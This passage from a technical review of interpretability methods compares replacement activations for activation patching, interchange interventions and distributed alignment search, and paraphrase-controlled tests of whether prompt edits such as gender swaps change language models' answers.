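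### Noise and replacement in the same experiments

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word replacement. For factual recall, they collected 145 pairs of prompts, where the two prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers, and used each prompt both as the original and as the counterfactual. GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of 49%. Zhang and Nanda either replaced the subject or added noise to it, then restored the MLP activations at the subject's last token, five adjacent layers at a time.

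With noise, the effect of restoring layers in GPT-2 XL peaked clearly around layer 16, but this peak hardly appeared with word replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Restoring several layers together also raised the peak. In the noise experiments, the peak for a window of layers was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring those layers separately, and single layers showed only a weak peak. So the evidence that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in a narrow band of layers depends partly on the use of noise and windows.

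The name-task experiment used 500 prompts in GPT-2 small and changed only the second "John", either replacing it with "Mary" or adding noise to it. A head counted as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average. A further experiment changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead. Heads that lowered performance are listed after the label "harmful".

| Words changed | Measure | Detected with replacement | Detected with noise |
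|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | LD | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9; harmful: L10H7, L11H10 | The same heads and L3H0 |
| Second "John" | Probability of "Mary" | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9; harmful: L10H7 | L3H0, L5H5, L7H9, L8H6; harmful: L0H10, L10H7, L11H10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | LD | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0; harmful: L10H7, L11H10 | The same heads |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Probability of "Mary" | L9H9 | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 |

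When the measure is logit difference (LD), word replacement and noise differ by one head in the first experiment and agree completely in the second. Choosing a different pair of words changes the list of heads far more than switching from replacement to noise. The methods disagree more when the measure is probability, and replacement sometimes finds fewer heads. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" left the original answer with a probability of only 0.03, so a harmful head such as L11H10 could hardly lower it further. With noise, the probability was 0.13. Zhang and Nanda see this as a flaw in using probability as the measure.

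The evidence against noise is stronger on the task about years. Replacing the last two digits with "01" identified heads L6H9, L7H10, L8H11 and L9H1, all of which earlier studies had found by other methods. Noise identified a largely different set, including L6H1, which was harmful when measured by LD but helpful when measured by probability. On the Python docstring task, both methods found the largest effects in the same two heads, L3H0 and L3H6, but noise with LD also picked out many others.

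### Why noise may mislead

Attention head L0H10 is the clearest anomaly in the name results. Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by attending from the second "John" to the first, but adding noise made it appear harmful. Zhang and Nanda found that the noise removed most of this attention. The head is in the first layer, so it takes the noisy embedding directly as input.

They also examined the name movers, the attention heads that copy the answer. In the original sentences, these heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made "John" the answer, and the name movers attended to "John" in the same way. With noise, the heads gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John".

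The noisy sentence no longer repeats a recognisable name, so neither person is a better answer than the other. We would expect attention to divide similarly if "Alice" replaced the second "John", so the divided attention does not by itself show that noise broke the mechanism.

Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers' attention, gives better evidence. After word replacement, restoring these heads fully recovered the preference for "Mary", with a scaled effect of 1.04, and the name movers' attention nearly returned to normal. After noise, the effect was only 0.49, and the name movers' attention did not recover. Zhang and Nanda speculate that noise also corrupts other information reaching the name movers, which restoring the S-inhibition heads cannot correct. Repeating the test with "Alice" would help separate the effects of noise and of losing the repetition.

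Their broader explanation is that noise puts the model in states it never encountered in training, known as out-of-distribution states. A component's behaviour in such states may be a poor guide to its normal role. Replacing one name or landmark with another avoids this problem, at least in the counterfactual run, because the new prompt is as ordinary as the old one. The patched run is riskier because it combines activations from two sentences. Even if each activation is normal by itself, the combination can produce the contradictory signals that Li and Janson count as spoofing.

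Zhang and Nanda avoid calling the results from noise illusory or inflated. When they tested arithmetic in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the pattern from factual recall reversed for addition and subtraction, where replacing the numbers gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result. They conclude that the choice of method can affect the results rather unpredictably.

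Li and Janson also found that noise can make an effect look less concentrated in particular layers. They repeated the factual-recall experiment in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with an optimal constant instead of adding noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest figure with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise also removed less information about the subject, leaving the correct answer with a probability of 12.3%, compared with 8.7% for the constant. The height of a peak is a poor guide to which method is right, because noise raises some peaks and lowers others.

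### Counterfactuals, averages and constants in a benchmark

In their 2025 benchmark, Mueller and colleagues compared three sources of replacement activations for finding circuits, keeping everything else the same. They used edge attribution patching, a fast approximation that multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the LD. They built circuits of several sizes from the highest-ranked edges and scored each by how far its faithfulness was from 1, so 0 is the best score.

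| Model and task | Random edges | Dataset average | Optimal constant | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The counterfactuals had the best score in each case. They also beat the averages in all eight other combinations of model and task on the public test set, for which computing optimal constants would have taken too long. But the test favoured counterfactuals because it replaced all activations outside the circuit with counterfactual ones, and Mueller and colleagues say they expected the result for this reason. They also simplified optimal ablation by learning the constants in advance, whereas Li and Janson adjusted them together with the circuit.

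A second score rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the full model. The ranking of the three sources on this score depended on the model. On the name task in GPT-2 small, counterfactuals scored 1.20, optimal constants 0.95 and averages 0.29. In Qwen, averages scored 0.71, optimal constants 0.70 and counterfactuals 0.26, slightly below random edges at 0.28.

Only one test evaluated the methods without counterfactuals. Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to perform the name task with a known circuit, then checked how well each method ranked the true edges above the others. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averages scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and counterfactuals 0.73. The differences are small and come from a single artificial model, but they suggest that much of the large advantage of counterfactuals in the main test came from how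 that test was set up.

A competition based on the benchmark produced evidence about how to select edges, but not about which replacement is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new methods for finding circuits, several of which improved on the earlier scores. Successful entries combined the rankings from different methods or discarded edges whose effects changed sign between samples. The report repeats the benchmark's figures for the three sources of replacements and again evaluates all the circuits with counterfactuals.

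### The replacement helps define the circuit

Miller and colleagues compared the procedures in seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in which parts of the model they replaced, at which tokens, with what values and in which direction. These choices change other figures as well as the name circuit's 87% faithfulness.

One example is a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that identifies which of three sports an athlete plays. The original study replaced the connections outside the circuit with averages. When Miller and colleagues used activations from other prompts instead, accuracy fell to zero. They explain that with averages, a model that lacks the relevant information guesses among the three sports and is right 33% of the time, whereas activations from a baseball player's prompt push it towards baseball. The original study's aim was to find where the model recalls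 the sport, not to isolate the complete circuit. Replacing the circuit itself destroyed performance with either method, so the study's conclusion about where recall happens still holds.

The docstring circuit's score also depended on the replacement method. Its discoverers replaced the activations of whole heads outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, and reported that the circuit answered 58% of prompts correctly, compared with 56% for the full model. Miller and colleagues got very different results when they replaced connections instead of whole heads, and the score then rose sharply when they used averages as the replacements.

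A mismatch can also make a good search method look bad. In a study of two transformers built with Tracr, the researchers defined the correct circuit by replacing activations with zeros, but searched for it by replacing them with activations from other prompts. Information that all the prompts share survives the second kind of replacement but not the first, so the search could leave out the edges that carry it. The researchers counted those omissions as errors. Two of the search methods also removed whole components, although the correct circuit was defined as a set of edges. After Miller and colleagues corrected both mismatches, all three search methods found the correct circuits perfectly.

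Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not have a single best circuit, because the choice of replacement partly defines the task. If everything outside the name circuit is set to zero, the circuit has to include the mechanism that makes the model expect a name. If it is replaced with averages over name sentences, those averages can preserve the expectation, so the circuit can leave that mechanism out. In a discussion of the work, Miller and colleagues agreed that averages over general web text should work as well as zeros for finding the larger mechanism.

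### Working without a second prompt

The main argument for using noise, zeros or averages is that they work on ordinary text and on tasks without a clean pair of prompts, such as spelling. They also avoid the judgement needed to write counterfactuals, which Li and Janson describe as subjective and different for every task.

To read a model's intermediate predictions, Li and Janson replaced the outputs of all later attention layers at the last token with learned constants and let the MLPs finish the computation. The result shows what the model could predict from the information that had reached the last token so far. They tested this in GPT-2 XL on 15 text-classification datasets and compared it with the tuned lens, which uses a linear formula to translate an intermediate activation into a final one. With correct examples in the prompt, their method gave a larger gain over the model's own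 final accuracy than the tuned lens did on 12 of the datasets. On a dataset about Wikipedia topics, the best intermediate layer exceeded the final accuracy by 18.0 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the tuned lens.

The constants also performed well in circuit discovery. On the name task, circuits with 1,000 edges had a 32% lower loss when Li and Janson used optimal constants outside the circuit than when they used counterfactuals. Some advantage is expected, because they chose the constants to minimise that loss. Their comparison with circuits that researchers had found by hand is more informative. With the other methods, automatic searches found circuits that were no larger than the manual ones but had 70% to 85% less loss. With optimal constants, the reduction was only 29% for names and 42% for years. If the manual circuits contain most of the important components, as Li and Janson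 argue, the other methods made them look worse than they are.

Learning a constant still requires a dataset, and the choice of dataset can hide components just as a matched pair can. For example, a constant learned only from sentences about giving can preserve the information that a name should come next. More varied text would help expose the components that supply this information, but it would also expose many that have nothing to do with choosing between Mary and John.

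### Choosing a method

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words whenever possible, and using noise only when the tokens cannot be aligned or no similar word exists. That advice suits questions about a specific distinction, such as Mary versus John. Other methods are better for questions about the whole behaviour, or about text with no natural counterpart.

| Question | Suitable replacement | Main risk |
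|---|---|---|
| Which components distinguish "Mary" from "John"? | A matched counterfactual | It misses what both prompts share |
| What produces the whole behaviour, including the expectation of a name? | Zeros, or averages over general text | The new values may disrupt unrelated processes |
| Which components matter in prompts that have no matched pair? | Optimal constants, or dataset averages if constants take too long to learn | The dataset determines what counts as important |
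| Where does a word matter if no similar word can replace it? | Noise on its embeddings | The model may behave abnormally |

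## Using several replacements to tell internal variables apart

A patch that changes the answer shows that an activation matters, but not necessarily what it represents. In the Mary and John example, the counterfactual prompt has Mary give the drink, which changes the answer from "Mary" to "John". Suppose a researcher copies one activation from the counterfactual run into the original run, and the answer changes to "John". The activation may carry the name "John", or it may carry only a position, "the second name in the sentence", which a later component looks up in the original prompt. John is the second name in that prompt, so both explanations predict the same result, and testing more pairs of this kind would not separate them.

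Other counterfactuals can. In the table below, the original names are always Mary, John, John.

| Names in the counterfactual | Its answer | Prediction if the activation carries the name | Prediction if it carries the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | John (second name) | John | John |
| John, Mary, Mary | John (first name) | John | Mary |
| Alice, Bob, Alice | Bob (second name) | Bob | John |

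With the replacement John, Mary, Mary, the two explanations predict different answers, but the model would also answer "Mary" if the patch did nothing. Alice, Bob, Alice avoids this problem, because "Bob" would suggest that the patch carries the name, "John" would suggest that it carries the position, and "Mary" would support neither explanation. "John" would be especially informative because it is not the correct answer to either prompt. The model could hardly produce it without combining the position from one sentence with the names from the other.

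### From a hypothesis to an exact prediction

An interchange intervention is activation patching in which the researcher predicts the exact new output in advance. The prediction comes from a causal model, a small program that sets out the steps the language model supposedly takes. Each variable in the program depends on earlier ones. The procedure is as follows:

1. Write the hypothesis as a causal model.
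2. Choose pairs of prompts on which rival variables lead to different answers.
3. Discard the pairs in which the language model gets either prompt wrong.
4. Run the causal model on the original prompt, but give one variable the value it has on the counterfactual. The result is the predicted answer.
5. Run the language model on the original prompt, patch in the activation that supposedly carries the variable, and compare its answer with the prediction.

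The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the two answers match.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to, adding the ones digits and carrying a 1 if the sum is ten or more. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. Running the causal model on 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 gives 32 instead of 42. A patch that produces "32" is better evidence than one that only makes "42" less likely, since many kinds of damage could do the latter.

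Even a perfect score supports a causal model only for the interventions performed. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, describe a model with such a score as a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under those interventions. Two variables can both score 100% if none of the pairs distinguishes them.

### Answer order and answer letter

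The benchmark's question about the colour of a box shows how to choose such pairs. The options are A. gray, B. black, C. white and D. brown. Mueller and colleagues hypothesise that a model first works out the position of the correct option, here the fourth, and then looks up the letter at that position. The predictions below are for a new order, new letters or both:

| Options in the counterfactual | Its answer | Prediction if the activation carries the position | Prediction if it carries the letter |
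|---|---|---|---|
| A. gray, B. black, C. brown, D. white | C | C | C |
| E. gray, Z. black, F. white, L. brown | L | D | L |
| E. gray, Z. black, F. brown, L. white | F | C | F |

The last counterfactual is the only one in which each variable predicts a different answer and none predicts the original answer, D. It also covers the case of an activation that carries only the colour, which would leave the answer at D because brown is correct in both prompts.

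The benchmark averages its scores over all three kinds of counterfactual, which makes low scores hard to interpret. An activation that carries only the letter would score about 33% as a representation of the position, because patching either variable should have the same effect when only the order changes. A patch that does nothing would also score about 33%, because patching the position should not change the output when only the letters differ. Scores for the position therefore need to be well above a third to be good evidence that an activation represents it.

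### Distributed alignment search

Replacing a whole activation works poorly when it carries both variables. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the model represents the position by their sum and the letter by their difference. The original activation is (3, 1), with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. The counterfactual activation is (1, 5), with a sum of 6 and a difference of −4. Replacing both numbers changes both variables. Replacing only the first number gives (1, 1), and replacing only the second gives (3, 5), neither of which has a sum of 6. To change the position and leave the letter alone, the researcher needs (4, 2), which has the new sum and the old difference.

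This amounts to replacing the activation along one direction, in this case the direction in which both numbers rise together. For an activation h and a direction v of length 1, the patch is

h_patched = h_original + (v · h_counterfactual − v · h_original) v

The dot product v · h measures how far the activation h extends along v. The formula replaces this value with its counterfactual value and leaves the part of h at right angles to v unchanged. Several such directions span a subspace, and the researcher can replace the values along all of them at once.

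Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, learns which directions to use:

1. Choose an activation, such as the residual stream at the last token after layer 15, and start with k random directions at right angles to one another.
2. For each pair of prompts, use the causal model to predict the answer.
3. Patch the activation along the k directions and let the rest of the language model run.
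4. Measure how little probability the language model gives to the predicted answer, and adjust the directions by gradient descent to raise it.
5. After many pairs, test the directions on pairs that the search has not used.

The researcher chooses the number of directions. Mueller and colleagues used 16 for the position of the correct option. For the letter, they used half as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions, reasoning that token representations need more room. Success with that many directions localises the letter to a particular layer and token, but gives little information about where the letter is within the activation.

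### Results on the benchmark

The benchmark's second track, on causal variables, covers five tasks: the questions about colours, school science questions, two-digit addition, facts about cities, and the choice between two names. It compares DAS with patching the whole activation and with methods that learn to select parts of it, either single dimensions, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons, or features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large collection.

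The results for Llama-3.1 8B are percentages of correct predictions, averaged over layers, with the best layer's percentage in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions: position | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Colour questions: letter | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Science questions: position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
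| Addition: carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Cities: continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Cities: country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |

DAS leads in every row, as we would expect, because it is the only method that builds its directions from the causal model's predictions. Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point for methods without that help. More surprisingly, SAE features do no better than neurons, even though researchers train autoencoders to find more meaningful units. In the best layer, however, another method can beat DAS. In Gemma-2 2B, selected neurons scored 99% on the letter in science questions, compared with 94% for DAS.

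In Gemma, DAS could isolate the position in a plausible sequence, first in the middle layers at the letter of the correct option, and then at the last token, where the model produces its answer. Copying the whole activation also scores 100% on the letter in the best layer, but this is trivial because the activation at the last token of the last layer determines the next token, so copying it also copies the answer.

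The city task tests whether a patch changes one fact about a city without changing others. When the prompt is about which continent Paris is in, replacing the continent with Tokyo's should change the answer to "Asia", while replacing only the country should leave it as "Europe". Mueller and colleagues balanced the prompts so that the answer should change in half of them. Replacing the whole activation changes all the facts together, so it scores close to 50%.

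On the name task, they looked for the place and name signals that Wang and colleagues had found in the S-inhibition heads. They refitted the earlier formula to their own sentences, so this causal model predicts LD instead of a word:

LD = 0.048 + 2.005 · place + 0.768 · name

As before, a reversed signal counts as −1. The predicted LD is 2.82 with no patch, 1.29 with the name reversed, −1.19 with the place reversed and −2.73 with both reversed. DAS had a mean squared error of 2.20 for the place and 2.08 for the name, so its predictions were typically off by about 1.5 logits. This error is small compared with the 4-logit effect of the place, but as large as the effect of the name. Some of it presumably comes from differences between sentences that the formula ignores. Even so, the evidence for a separate name signal is much weaker than for a place signal.

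### When the pairs hide a rival

A poor choice of pairs can produce a convincing but false result, as happened with the carry. One set of pairs changed the carry and as little else as possible, for example 17 + 75 with the counterfactual 11 + 71. The original answer is 92, and removing the carry should make it 82. With these pairs, DAS seemed to find the carry at the last token in Llama's middle layers.

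But 82 is also the answer to 11 + 71, so the output would also be 82 if the activation represented the tens digit of the result, with no separate representation of the carry. The smallest edit was the wrong choice here because it changed both variables together. Random pairs separate them. With 17 + 25 as the original and 30 + 47 as the counterfactual, the output should be 32 if the activation represents the carry and 72 if it represents the tens digit. When Mueller and colleagues used random pairs, the alignment failed completely, so they concluded that the activation probably represents the tens digit.

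They do not show whether the models have a carry variable. A model may add without one, or it may represent the carry in a form that linear directions cannot capture.

Arad and colleagues report that in the competition based on the benchmark, one team submitted two versions of DAS that apply non-linear functions during training. On the city task in Llama, the simpler version raised the average score from 75% to 84% for the continent and from 58% to 70% for the country. The more flexible version did about equally well. On the carry, the simpler version scored 53%, no better than ordinary DAS.

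Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any variable, including one the model does not have. The method may learn to compute the variable itself, so a high score would not show that the model has it. They call for further controls before anyone treats the new scores as progress in understanding the models.

### Separating the answer from its wording

A language model can learn a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, even when the labels are arbitrary. If the examples use "cat" for statements that follow from a text and "dog" for those that do not, the model can label the next statement the same way. In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) tested whether models first infer the answer and then express it using the labels from the examples.

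Their original prompts used labels such as "cat" and "dog", while the counterfactuals used "true" and "false". The two prompts in a pair also ended with different test items. Suppose the model answers "dog" to the original and "true" to the counterfactual. The researchers copy one layer's activation at the counterfactual's last token into the original run. If the activation carries nothing relevant yet, the answer stays "dog". If it carries the answer word itself, the answer becomes "true". If it carries the inferred answer but not yet the word for it, the later layers should express that answer with the original prompt's label, "cat".

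All three answers appeared, in the expected order. In Gemma-7B, patches at layers 1 to 17 mostly left the answer as "dog". At layers 18 to 20, nearly every choice of labels gave the predicted translation in at least 70% of cases. From layer 21, "true" gradually replaced the translation. The pattern was similar for labels with no natural opposition, such as "foo" and "bar", and in three other models with up to 70 billion parameters.

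With only two labels, a patch that just confused the model might also turn "dog" into "cat" about half the time. Confusion is less likely to be the full explanation because, in a news task with more than two topics, the effect for the predicted label still peaked at similar layers, though it faded sooner. Some answers in that task were words outside the list of labels but close in meaning, such as "science" where the counterfactual's label was "sci/tech". The patch had apparently carried over the answer, but the later layers had not turned it into the correct label.

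Tao and colleagues raise a more serious objection to their own result, which is that the patched activation might contain only a description of the test item. The later layers might then compute the answer from that description before selecting a word, which would also produce "cat". Another replacement separates these explanations. Both prompts now use "true" and "false", but the counterfactual sets a different task, such as identifying the kind of text. Only the counterfactual contains examples of that task, so the later layers of the original run cannot compute the answer to it from the test item alone.

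The patched answers again matched the counterfactual's task, and the effect appeared at about the same layers. In all settings but one, the rate of predicted answers rose clearly above the 50% expected by chance before the translation effect disappeared. Tao and colleagues consider this weaker evidence than the change of labels, because a new task alters far more of the computation and the results varied more between tasks. They claim only that the models infer the answer largely before choosing the words, and do not claim to know how.

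The same approach extends to three variables. Anthropic's 2025 study of the prompt "The opposite of 'small' is" separately changed the operation, the operand (the word it applies to) and the language. The expected answer to the original prompt is "big". Asking for a synonym changes it to a word such as "little", replacing "small" with "hot" changes it to "cold", and asking in French changes it to "grand". Pairs of prompts that differ in more than one variable give the sharpest predictions. For example, if a researcher patches an activation from the English question about a synonym into the French question about an opposite, the answer should be "little" if the activation carries the finished word, but a French synonym of "petit", which is correct for neither prompt, if it carries only the operation.

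### Directions made from pairs

DAS needs a causal model and a search. A simpler way to get a direction is to average the differences between matched prompts:

v = mean(h_original − h_counterfactual)

h is the activation of the same component at the same token, and the mean is over many pairs. Anything that varies randomly from pair to pair tends to cancel. For example, if the original prompts are addition problems and the counterfactuals are subtraction problems, v should contain the change of operation.

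It also contains everything else that changes consistently along with the operation. Write each activation as a sum of contributions from the operation, the numbers and the result:

v = (change due to the operation) + (average change due to the numbers) + (average change due to the result)

When both prompts use the same numbers, the middle term is zero. But 25 + 13 is 38 and 25 − 13 is 12, and with positive numbers the sum is always larger than the difference. The direction therefore mixes "addition" with "large result", no matter how many pairs are averaged.

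Matching the results instead introduces a different confound. The sum of 25 and 13 equals the difference between 51 and 13, but a difference can only equal a sum of positive numbers if it starts from a larger first number, so v now mixes "subtraction" with "large first number". No single set of pairs isolates the operation. A researcher can compute one direction from each set and look for what they share, or test the direction on pairs in which the operation no longer predicts the size of the result.

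The average also doesn't show whether the model uses v, because it includes differences that later layers don't use as well as those that affect the answer. To test whether the model uses v, the researcher has to intervene along it with the patching formula that DAS uses. DAS, in contrast, selects directions for their effect on the answer, so it can select ones that the model doesn't normally use to produce that answer.

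### Can a patch create the variable it seems to find?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this weakness can produce an "interpretability illusion". Patching along a direction can change the answer only if the value along that direction differs between the two prompts and the direction can affect the output. A direction can get these two properties from unrelated components. One component differs between the prompts but is causally disconnected, meaning it has no effect on later layers. The other is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but normally has the same value on both prompts.

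Their toy network has one input, x, and three hidden units. H1 and H3 copy x, and H2 is always 0. The output is

output = 0 · H1 + 2 · H2 + 1 · H3

so the network returns x, and the information travels through H3. For an input of 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Now patch from 5 into 1 along the direction in which H1 and H2 rise equally. The patch raises H1 and H2 by 2 each, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5.

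This is the answer a successful interchange intervention should give. Yet H1 has no effect on the output, H2 is 0 for every input, and H3, which normally carries the information, has not changed. The patch used the difference in H1 to switch on H2. Replacing H1 and H2 outright gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so the two units have no effect when they take values that actually occur together.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. On the name task, DAS found a single direction inside an MLP layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, although the layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit Wang and colleagues had described. They do not reject the method, because they found another direction for the same information that further experiments supported. They argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem than patches inside an MLP, where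 many directions have no effect on the output of the next set of weights.

Makelov and colleagues also connect the problem to model editing. A small change to an MLP's weights can make a model state a different fact, and earlier work had found that such edits succeed even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. They show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit. An edit may therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, so its success does not show where the model stores the fact.

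Wu and colleagues, who include several developers of DAS, accept the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". They argue mainly that a genuine representation will usually include parts that later layers ignore. In the toy network, changing the input always moves H1 and H3 together, even though only H3 affects the output. They see nothing wrong with a direction that reflects this natural variation.

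They also criticise the test that Makelov and colleagues used, which removes the part of a direction that the next weights map to zero and then checks whether the patch still works. For H3, the one unit that everyone agrees is genuine, this removal leaves only 20% of the effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore wrongly reject H3.

This counterexample works only if the remaining part is not rescaled. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1, and they claim that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. In the toy network, rescaling removes the discrepancy, since the patch then gives 5 again. But the rescaled patch also gives 5 for the misleading direction through H1 and H2, so the test still cannot tell the two apart. The toy network shows that the problem is possible, but it is too simple to show whether the test detects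 it in a real model.

The disagreement about GPT-2 is partly about measurement. Wu and colleagues note that the directions in the MLP layers had an interchange intervention accuracy of only 0.0% to 4.2%, although the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. In their own work on another model, they had seen values of around 85%. They conclude that the search in the MLP layers had failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the patch reduced the logit difference, which can fall a long way without the answer changing. A researcher who relied on logit differences could therefore have accepted a misleading direction that the stricter accuracy score would have ruled out.

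Makelov et al. and Wu et al. agree that a patch along a learned direction can put the model into a state that neither prompt produces, but they disagree on whether the patch's effect then counts as a discovery about the model. Makelov et al. concede that the layer might contain two signals that normally cancel and that the patch separates, but they find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have such a pair. Wu et al. would count this kind of hidden structure as a finding in its own right.

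To learn how the model normally produces its answer, it helps to replace the whole component as well. If replacing one direction has a large effect and replacing the whole component has none, the direction may depend on a dormant pathway. This is a warning sign but not proof, because replacing the whole activation can also fail for other reasons. On the city task, it failed because it changed several facts at once. The researcher then has to find out where the information enters the component and which later components read it, as Makelov and colleagues did for the direction they accepted.

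## When the edit changes more than was intended

A replacement word has its own meaning, frequency, associations and grammar, so two matched prompts never differ in only one respect. Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model represents a patient's gender and changes "a 28-year-old man" to "a 28-year-old woman". Besides the gender, the edit changes which illnesses seem likely, which pronouns should follow and how common the phrase is in medical text. If an activation differs between the two runs, any of these changes could be the reason.

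### One variable, many possible edits

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, trace this problem to treatment variation irrelevance, the assumption in causal inference that every way of carrying out a treatment has the same effect. Suppose researchers tell people in a trial to exercise, and some swim while others run. If swimming and running lower blood pressure equally, the trial measures the effect of exercise. Otherwise it measures an average that depends on how many people chose each, and a second trial could get a different number without either being wrong.

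Prompts have the same problem. A researcher can change a patient's gender by replacing "male" with "female", by changing the pronouns or by changing the name. Each is an exact edit to the text, but "the effect of gender" is a single quantity only if the model responds to all three in the same way. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment, because it combines the variable with the words that express it. One of their tests, on race and pain treatment, changes both the patient's stated race and the patient's name.

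The literature on causal inference contains three remedies. First, a researcher can define the treatment more narrowly, for example as "replacing 'he' with 'she'" instead of "changing the gender". Second, they can try several versions and check that the effect is stable. Third, they can estimate an average effect across versions and state when that average is meaningful. Yang and colleagues use a form of the third remedy by comparing the edit with a rewording that should make no difference.

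### A paraphrase as the yardstick

The first experiment used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those in which gender matters medically. Swapping all the gendered words changed the answer of an 8-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 14.9% of the questions. Paraphrasing one randomly chosen sentence in each question changed 14.1% of the answers. The difference is about seven questions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27), so the result of the gender swap is not strong evidence that the model diagnoses men and women differently.

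In a 70-billion-parameter model, by contrast, the gender swap changed 7.4% of answers and the paraphrase changed 6.0%. The gap of about 13 questions was statistically significant (p = 0.04). This model does seem to respond to gender, but much less than it would appear to from the 7.4% alone.

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the targeted edit. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens changed by a paraphrase from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. They therefore had GPT-5.2 rewrite each prompt up to 50 times, aiming for a paraphrase whose share of changed tokens was within half a percentage point of the targeted edit's. In one 58-token description, the gender swap changed a single token, so the paraphrase changed only "somewhat" to "fairly".

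### The paired test

Counting changed answers misses smaller effects, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues therefore also compared the full probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) = Σ P(k) · log₂(P(k) / M(k))

P and Q are the model's probabilities for the possible answers k on the two prompts, and M is their average. The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when no answer has a nonzero probability under both. It is about 0.02 for the fall from 0.95 to 0.85.

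For each prompt i, the test then subtracts the divergence caused by the paraphrase from the one caused by the targeted edit:

Δᵢ = JSD(original, targeted edit) − JSD(original, paraphrase)

The null hypothesis is that the average Δ is zero or less, which would mean that the targeted edit changes the output no more than the paraphrase does. Here is an invented example with five prompts:

| Prompt | Gender swap | Paraphrase | Δ |
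|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.08 | −0.01 |

The average Δ is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.031. The test statistic is the average divided by its standard error:

t = 0.01 / (0.031 / √5) ≈ 0.7

With five prompts, t would have to exceed 2.1 to be significant at the 5% level, so these data give no evidence that the swap matters more than the paraphrase. With 100 prompts and the same average and spread, t would be about 3.2, well above the threshold of 1.7. A test that finds no significant difference may therefore just have too few prompts.

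### What survived the comparison

Yang and colleagues then reanalysed MedPerturb, a study that had reported that a patient's gender and writing style affect language models' treatment decisions. They used its 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions, which asked whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they need resources such as lab tests. The four edits swapped the gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added colourful language such as exclamations. Testing each combination of question and edit on two Llama models with five measures gave 120 tests.

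Only five results were significant after correcting for the number of tests, and all five were for the colourful-language edit in the 8B model. On the question about managing at home, that edit changed the answer 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question in either model.

Poor matching may explain part of the result for colourful language. The style edits often changed more than half as many tokens as the original contained, and some of the paraphrases changed far fewer. The paraphrases for the gender edits matched much more closely, with 196 of 200 within the half-point tolerance, so a mismatch in length does not explain why those edits had no significant effect.

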